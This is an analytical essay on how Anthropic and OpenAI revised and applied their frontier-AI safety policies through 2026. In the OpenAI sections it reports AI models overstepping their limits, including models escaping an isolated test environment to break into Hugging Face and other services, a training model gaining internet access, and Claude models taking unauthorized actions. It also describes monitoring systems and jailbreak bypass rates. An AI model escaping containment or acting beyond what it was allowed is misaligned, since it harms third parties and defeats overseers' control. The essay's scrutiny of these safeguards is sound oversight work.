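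In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year and admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, a minor lapse. More seriously, in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer that was supposed to make a pause come in time. It also conceded that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence, so the buffer was partly guesswork. Version 2.0, published that month, dropped the fixed buffer and extended the maximum interval between tests from three months to six.

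### The ways out

Every version of the policy let Anthropic go ahead without the required safeguards in some circumstances, and these became much broader over time.

| Version | When Anthropic could go ahead without the safeguards it had called for |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | If a rival had passed the same threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world |
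| 3.0 to 3.4 (since February 2026) | Whenever it judges the benefits to justify the risks, unless it has a clear lead or all its relevant rivals have strong safeguards |

The exception in version 1.0 was so narrow that it barely weakened the promise. To use it, Anthropic would have had to consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible. In version 2.0, a single careless competitor was enough for Anthropic to use the exception. To do so, it would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic did not say how it would find out what safeguards a competitor had.

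A casual reader could easily have missed this change because the opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic also dropped its original promise to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It did so in March 2025, in version 2.1, on the grounds that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups. That is a reasonable point about AI, but the change meant that Anthropic could reach ASL-3 without having said what would count as ASL-4.

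### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons, though it had not established that it had.

The main new protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material about weapons. Anthropic had described the plan in October 2024. It also planned to vary access based on how much it trusted the user, search past conversations for signs of misuse, and respond quickly when someone found a way round the filters. To protect the model weights, it planned to require several people's approval for access and to plant fake weights to catch thieves.

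Anthropic says the policy forced it to develop these safeguards faster because staff knew that a launch depended on them. It also says the policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. Outsiders cannot tell what Anthropic would have done without the policy, but the first claim is believable because the safeguards were specific, the company needed them for a product it wanted to sell, and it says their cost was reasonable.

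Eight days before the launch, however, Anthropic had made the security standard easier to meet. Version 2.2 of its policy excluded all "sophisticated insiders" from the thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Earlier, the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that a trick to defeat the filters was more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. But a single thief could post the weights online for everyone, so theft and widespread misuse are not as separate as this argument suggests.

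There is no public evidence that Anthropic would have failed the older standard. But Anthropic changed the requirement just before having to meet it, and outsiders could not check whether the company would otherwise have had to delay the launch.

### Anthropic's reasons for dropping the promise

Competition was the main reason. Anthropic argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

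This argument has some force, but version 2 already had an exit clause for that situation. Anthropic could have kept the promise until a rival actually behaved recklessly and then used the clause, which required it to admit the risk and lobby for regulation. Every other company could make the same argument, and then none would pause.

Anthropic also said that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. The company had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic found it hard to persuade governments or competitors to act on evidence like this.

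The ambiguity makes any if-then promise harder to check, but it does not justify Anthropic dropping its own commitment. When Anthropic was unsure in 2025, it added the safeguards anyway, and it could have continued to do so.

Anthropic's higher safety levels might have required security that no single company can provide. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which describes five levels of security for model weights. The top level is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and RAND called it "currently not possible". Governments had also moved slowly, and the US government had come to prioritize competitiveness over safety.

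The original promise required Anthropic to pause, perhaps for years, if nobody could build the safeguards. The company evidently realized that it would not do this while others continued. It could have kept the promise on paper by defining ASL-4 so loosely that it was bound to pass, but it said it rejected this option because doing so would undermine the spirit of the policy. Rejecting it was the more honest choice and counts in the company's favour.

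### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Read strictly, Anthropic's promise to pause was probably never triggered. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold for automating AI research. If that was right, and the ASL-3 safeguards covered the risks that had already appeared, the condition for a pause was never met while the promise was in force. But Anthropic alone made this determination, and it admitted that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

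The company also followed its own procedure for changes, under which the board approves a new version after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. It published a long explanation on the day version 3.0 took effect, so this revision was much more open than many of those Zhu found. But the explanation does not contain the word "pause". The policy's change log covers the rewrite in two sentences, one of which refers readers to the explanation, while the earlier change about insiders received a full paragraph. Anthropic has posted marked-up comparisons for several smaller revisions, but its version list showed none for this one.

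Anthropic's defenders can say that the promise was never absolute. The company always called the policy a living document, and the clause about competitors was public from October 2024. Critics reply that Anthropic let people believe it was absolute, and some of their best evidence comes from the company itself. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic described the previous version as a commitment to keep its own models' risk acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Readers can hardly be blamed for having understood the promise the same way. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped to draft the policy, also published an essay called *RSPs are pauses done right*.

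It is fairest to say that Anthropic made a real promise with a power to amend it, and used that power before the promise could become burdensome. Some people had probably relied on the promise, and for them the effect was much the same as a breach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that many of the company's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for, though he does not say how many had the pause in mind. Any who did had already joined by the time the promise looked burdensome to keep, which is the time inconsistency described earlier.

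### What replaced the promise

In version 3.0, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The two differ most for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any company with such a system be able to show that even state-backed thieves could not steal it and that the company's chief executive could not misuse it. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, central records of all important development work, regular tests of its models' behaviour and published reports. It wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

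Anthropic would still delay a model in two situations. Both involve what it calls a highly capable model, roughly one that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

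These conditions leave out the case that matters most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. They also favour going ahead when the facts are unclear, because Anthropic must delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals, and it admits that it will often lack this. (OpenAI's framework has a competitor clause too.)

Anthropic's new promise is more credible than the old one, but the reason is slightly disappointing: it now applies only in the situations where Anthropic would have the least reason to break it. In the earlier example, a lab kept its pledge only if a pause cost less than $150 million. A company with a clear lead loses little by pausing, and a company whose rivals are all careful loses less than it would against reckless ones.

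Besides these conditions, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it expressly does not treat as hard commitments. Some are demanding enough to be useful. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways past its weapons filters that would match all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people who find such flaws. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed this goal in October 2026, after comparing its automated system with several months of bounty results and grading the comparison itself.

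The company also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must describe its safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on misaligned AI on eight numbered claims, such as that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and includes a review of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model. The chief executive and one other official normally approve each report. If Anthropic admits that the industry's risk is high and relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to it, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

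Outside experts have to review a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that an independent researcher could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers see nearly everything and publish their opinion, but they cannot stop a release, and Anthropic asks for their comments up to 30 days after they receive the report. Readers therefore learn more than under the old policy about how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are, but the policy no longer has a general rule about how much risk is unacceptable.

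### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times between April and July 2026. Some changes strengthened outside control. Since April, the Trust has been able to demand an external review and has had to approve the reviewers. Other changes are harder to classify, such as the May rewrite of the threshold for new kinds of biological weapon. The threshold is stricter in that it now covers disasters comparable to COVID-19, rather than only far worse ones. But to meet it, a model now has to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, whereas before it only had to give significant help to a team.

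The definition of automated AI research changed most. In February, the test was whether a model could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) explained what doubling the rate meant. If AI normally improves by a factor of 9 in a year, measured in effective compute, then doubling the rate means two years' worth of improvement in one, or a factor of $9^2 = 81$.

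Let $r$ be the current rate of progress, $b$ the rate Anthropic would expect now without significant help from AI, and $h$ the fastest rate it had sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. The April version required

$$r \ge 2b.$$

In July, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company changed this to

$$r \ge 2\max(b,h).$$

Suppose progress would have slowed to half its historical best without AI, so that $h=1$ and $b=0.5$, and AI has brought it back up to 1.1. That meets the April threshold, since 1.1 is more than twice 0.5, but not the July one, since 1.1 is well short of 2. Anthropic made the change because it wanted to detect a runaway acceleration, and AI that merely offsets a slowdown from other causes need not lead to one. Both versions also require that automation plausibly explain much of the doubling. Alternatively,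 the company can meet the threshold with models that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost.

The July definition is sensible but harder to meet. It also depends on $b$, the pace research would have without AI assistance, which nobody can observe. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

### METR's access and its limits

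Under such a definition, it matters a great deal who can see the evidence. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, and said it could require narrow redactions to their reports but could not veto them. Bank examiners, however, work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR is a nonprofit that Anthropic invited in.

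METR published two assessments on 5 November. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. For this review, METR read a private version of the August report and much other unpublished data.

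The second was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that AI's help with research probably explained most of the speed-up. The finding was awkward for Amodei. As ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) pointed out, he had called for slower progress two months earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

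Readers could not fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help competitors do the same. But the same reason applies to almost anything important about automated research, so even a narrow redaction rule may remove most of the important evidence on this topic.

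METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. The public still has to trust METR's judgment, but that is much better than having to trust Anthropic's. If the only reports had been Anthropic's own, the company could have left out the disagreement about the threshold.

### After the threshold

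Five days after METR's reports, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its public share offering that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. In an earlier version, it had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes both documents. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day before the announcement, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was unsure.

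A company can be liable to investors for false statements in a prospectus. Anthropic therefore had legal reasons to tell shareholders the truth about whether it had met one of its safety policy's thresholds, even though nobody could sue it simply for rewriting the policy.

Version 2 had a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration. To continue after crossing it, Anthropic would have needed stronger safeguards or a reason to use its escape clause. Under version 3.4, it has to slow down only if one of the two situations involving competitors applies. Amodei's remark that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" suggests that Anthropic has no clear lead, and few people think that all its competitors have strong safeguards.

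Even the duty to get an outside review is uncertain. It applies to reports that cover a highly capable *model*, and Anthropic has said that it reached the threshold because of models it expects to build. On a literal reading, its next Risk Report might not need a review. It would be strange for the company to insist on that reading, since it has already given METR access.

Anthropic slowed down voluntarily. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced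 models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable.

Anthropic had already stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks that summer, after two incidents in which its models took unauthorized actions during tests, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before going back, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports.

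Anthropic paused at least twice in the year it dropped its promise to pause, which counts against the view that the company abandoned caution in February. But Anthropic chose the length of each pause and the conditions for ending it, and without the promise, outsiders could not have pointed to a broken rule if it had decided not to pause.

A short pause may also cost the company less than it feared. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on news of the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been pleased that the delay was only six weeks. A year-long pause while competitors kept going would probably cost it much more.

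Critics remain unimpressed. The Future of Life Institute condemned Anthropic in November for racing towards self-improving AI, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he calls the standard it sets for the industry "woefully inadequate" and doubts that a good example is worth much if Anthropic has to race to the front to set it.

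Amodei still rejects a general halt as "infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that if Anthropic stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". That is also a promise to pause, but it depends only on what the company believes. He wants a firmer commitment in law, which would block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is close to what Anthropic promised on its own in 2023, but it would also bind competitors, which answers the company's main objection to its old promise.

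### The limits Anthropic kept with the Pentagon

The week it dropped the pause, Anthropic refused to drop two other commitments. It had a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million, and it did not allow the department to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. On 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until the end of that week to agree.

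Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different statute, while it considered the case.

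These limits were easier to keep than the promise to pause. Anthropic had presented them to a particular customer, the Pentagon, which could not remove them without Anthropic's consent, and everyone would have noticed if Anthropic had given in. Keeping them cost the company government business but did not slow its research, so it could refuse the Pentagon without falling behind other AI companies. Giving in would also have angered staff and customers while the whole industry was watching.

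Judge Lin protected Anthropic's freedom to insist on the limits but did not require Anthropic to keep them, so the company can still give them up in its next contract.

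## OpenAI's safety framework and its 2026 pauses

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment before it ever applied. OpenAI had a similar rule, and in 2026 it concluded that one of its models had reached the danger level at which that rule called for a halt. An earlier OpenAI pledge should have been easier to check because it included a number.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. When he left, Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. About six people familiar with the team told Fortune that month that management had repeatedly refused its requests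 for chips and that it had never received close to the promised 20%.

OpenAI told US senators that summer that the pledge covered safety work across the whole company, not one team. That is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which introduced the team and promised the computing power in the same sentence. The broader reading also makes the pledge much easier to keep, since the computing power used to run ChatGPT's safety filters might then count towards it.

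Even the 20% figure was imprecise. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and doubled that every year, a constant 20 units a year would fall from 20% of the total to 2.5% by the fourth year. If the 20 units had to cover all four years, the share would fall from 5% to about 0.6%. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI can still say it has time. It does not appear to have published figures that would let anyone check its progress.

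### Two versions of the framework

OpenAI's broader promises are in its Preparedness Framework. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), graded four kinds of risk from low to critical: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting on their own. OpenAI planned to test each model with and without safeguards, and the score with safeguards determined whether the company could release the model or develop it further. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this version with the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has only two levels, High and Critical.

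| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a High model | Only if safeguards bring the risk down to medium | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Developing a Critical model further | Only if safeguards bring the risk down to high, except for work that improves safety | Not until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard |
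| Persuasion | Tracked | Dropped |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research only |
| Models that copy themselves and resist shutdown | Tracked | Research only |
| AI that improves AI | Tracked, as part of model autonomy | Tracked separately |
| When to test | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, among other times | Before release, and during development if forecasts justify it |
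| Outside audits of test results | Promised | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and it is feasible |
| Emergency drills | At least yearly | Deprioritized |

Both versions let OpenAI release a model rated High once its safeguards were good enough, but OpenAI changed how it would judge the safeguards. By 2025 it considered rerunning the same tests on the safeguarded model a flawed approach. This is a fair criticism, because a model may score low by refusing the examiner's requests and still help a determined attacker. Staff now write a report on each safeguard, and the company judges whether the remaining risk is small enough.

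That approach assesses safeguards better, but it is a weaker basis for a promise because outsiders have no score to compare with a limit. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from ailabwatch, makes both points. It calls the new version clearer, and much better on the danger from misaligned models inside the company, but says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that its safeguards worked.

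The 2025 rule for Critical models is stricter as written. OpenAI said it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. But it had not specified any, and its appendix of examples covered only High models. OpenAI would therefore write the standard itself and decide when it was good enough to end the halt.

The company did not simply raise its thresholds, either. In 2023 a model reached Critical in hacking if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". In 2025 it was enough to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is easier to reach. For AI research, one of the new Critical tests is whether a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months running. If "several" means four, OpenAI would have made 20 months of progress at the 2024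 pace before that test called for a halt. (A superhuman research agent would also count as Critical, which might trigger the rule sooner.)

OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which is death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But in 2023 OpenAI had described a Critical model as one that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, and had called this "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". Such a weapon could plainly do that much damage. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was also unconvinced, and reported a recommendation from OpenAI's own model o3 to restore persuasion at least as a research topic. OpenAI had a better case on nuclear weapons, because it cannot study them properly without classified information, and building one requires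 material that is very hard to get.

### The clause about rivals

In 2025 OpenAI also gave itself a way to lower its requirements, as Anthropic had with its escape clause. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it can adjust its own in the same area, but only if:

- it judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
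- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to prove this.

The duty to tell the public is valuable because it prevents OpenAI from quietly backing away from its commitments. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because once one dangerous system is on the market, each further one seems to add little risk. If the first release creates a 10% chance of disaster and each later one adds one percentage point, five more companies could each call their own contribution insignificant while together raising the chance to 15%.

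OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. OpenAI has no duty to announce anything when the group does this.

The advisory group cannot block a release. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse that decision, and OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general also cover the board's safety committee.

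### Astra and the August pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test of hacking ability. They broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

A month later, OpenAI acted under the framework over Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the July incident. Critics had already accused the company of breaching the framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, a dispute that falls under California's law on published safety frameworks, but no OpenAI model had yet reached the Critical level. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It paused internal work on Astra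 that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety framework required the company to slow Astra's release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that this may have been the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of its hacking capabilities.

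On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. For two weeks the company had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some Astra training continued under the new controls, but a significant number of jobs remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

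OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which can alert staff. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company said monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This is a different quantity from the 20% it pledged in 2023. If running those models used 40% of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would use another 8%.

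OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. That description understates the 2025 revision, though OpenAI had never had to apply the part about Critical models to a real case. In May, OpenAI (2026) had still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

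The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) and announced that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Experts had watched the model find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI planned to release Astra soon but to limit its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers before offering them more widely for defensive work. By November, a version called GPT-6.2 Astra was publicly available.

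The published evidence on safeguards was encouraging but left a lot to judgment. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten would still get past the refusals at least once with probability $1-0.915^{10}$, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses further filters and bans accounts, so the true risk should be much lower, but the framework sets no numerical limit for it.

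### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a model in training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's account, reports that the monitoring system detected the access within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours.

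The monitoring OpenAI had paid for in August therefore worked, but the people involved appear to have missed the 30-minute standard the company had announced a month earlier. OpenAI might answer that the alert was not in the most serious category. It has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This stops a model sooner once someone has decided to do so, but it doesn't speed up the decision.

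During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞, a model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Frontier training takes place without an internet connection. The document describes OpenAI's practices more fully than the 2025 framework did, but it does not replace the framework's thresholds. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December.

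### Why OpenAI stopped

On a favourable view, OpenAI wrote down in advance what it would do about a dangerous model, and then did it despite the cost. The events of 7 August support this view. Astra had not attacked anyone, and OpenAI stopped work on it mainly because of a test result and a category in an existing policy. Because of the rating, OpenAI also gave Astra stricter security and broader monitoring than other models had. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it accepted these without waiting for competitors. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic had argued days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI did not say it was using its clause about rivals.

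The less favourable view is that the July break-in forced OpenAI to act. The company describes the two-week training pause as a response to that incident, and the September pause followed another one. The model most responsible in July was a research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, so the rule about halting development would probably not have applied to it. Under the 2025 framework, a model at that level needed safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", but the break-in happened during a test. Much of what OpenAI did in August was meant to fill this gap.

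It is also doubtful that OpenAI halted Astra's development in the ordinary sense, since work that met the new controls continued. The company can reply that it only suspected a Critical rating until 1 September, and that by then it had specified the controls the framework called for. That defence is consistent with the framework's text, but it works because OpenAI had left the Critical standard undefined. OpenAI then wrote the standard and evaluated it itself, all within 25 days.

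In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not do so. It approved Astra under the old rules and only announced a rewrite, so critics are not quite right to say that it rewrote the rules once they applied. It is not yet clear whether the new rules will be weaker. On the whole, the framework probably determined how OpenAI treated Astra, while the incidents determined how seriously it took the rest of its training.

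### Outside assessors and dismissed researchers

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in mid-November that it had reached agreements with four outside assessors that study or test AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. This improves on the 2025 framework, under which the company brought in outsiders only when it thought a release warranted it. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had already published their own reports on the July incident.

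The scope and the delays are the important terms, because an assessor who agrees to examine monitoring may never see the evidence behind a capability rating, and a report published a month after a release cannot influence that release.

Enforcement depends largely on employees, who see much more than most outsiders. Under the 2025 framework, any employee can report a suspected violation or ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendations. Any employee can also propose that OpenAI disclose an incident, and the advisory group settles disagreements.

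On 9 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company's complaint was about the manner of communication with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

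The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company has good reason to punish real breaches of confidentiality, and it will not let assessors in if it cannot trust staff to keep secrets. But an employee with a safety concern cannot tell whether the three lost their jobs for mishandling information or for being too frank with an evaluator. If frankness seems at all likely to have been the reason, keeping quiet is safer. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing rules on what staff may tell its assessors and letting someone outside management decide disputes. The agreements with the four assessors may help, since they make some of these conversations official.

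### Limits for every lab

OpenAI now argues that no company can solve this alone. In September, its head of global affairs called for Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Until then, OpenAI would support state laws. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI backed "pacing the frontier", a combination of joint action by the leading labs and government measures to change their incentives and help them monitor one another. Axios reported that the labs had also signed a joint letter on pacing.

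Each lab would lose less by pausing if its competitors were bound by the same limits, as in the earlier example of the lab that broke its pledge. Governments would probably have to take part, because competitors that agree among themselves to slow their products risk breaking antitrust law.

But OpenAI has so far proposed a general direction more than a specific limit. It has published detailed proposals on cybersecurity and promised that proposals on pacing would follow "soon". The pacing proposals would have to settle who rates a model, since Astra's rating came from its own developer. They would also have to settle who verifies that a lab has stopped, since OpenAI's pauses became public only because OpenAI announced them.

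## OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI can rewrite its safety framework on its own, but it needs a state official's consent to end some of its other safety promises. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, a form of regulatory forbearance, and OpenAI made safety commitments in return. Just over a year later, California sued OpenAI over its safety record, but under other laws.

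### Why two state officials had power over OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. It later raised money through a for-profit arm that the nonprofit controlled. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain, OpenAI planned in 2024 to end the nonprofit's control of that arm and turn the nonprofit into a separate philanthropic body with no explicit connection to AI safety.

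A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose. The people it is meant to help are often too numerous to defend their own interests, so state law gives that job to the attorney general. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case were "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, including those incorporated elsewhere. Neither official needed a law about AI, because both could threaten to argue in court that the nonprofit was giving away something it held for the public.

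Delaware Attorney General Kathleen Jennings wrote to OpenAI in October 2024 to ask about its for-profit plan. Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) noted that billions of dollars in investment depended on the plan. After pressure from Jennings and California Attorney General Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. It could still turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. It could also remove the caps on investors' profits, as *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* describes.

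### The terms

Jennings announced a "statement of no objection" on 28 October 2025. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a 28-paragraph agreement between Bonta's office and OpenAI, is dated the day before. The two sets of commitments overlap heavily.

The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Under the California memorandum, it keeps these powers as long as it holds a special class of shares, which its board can decide to give up.

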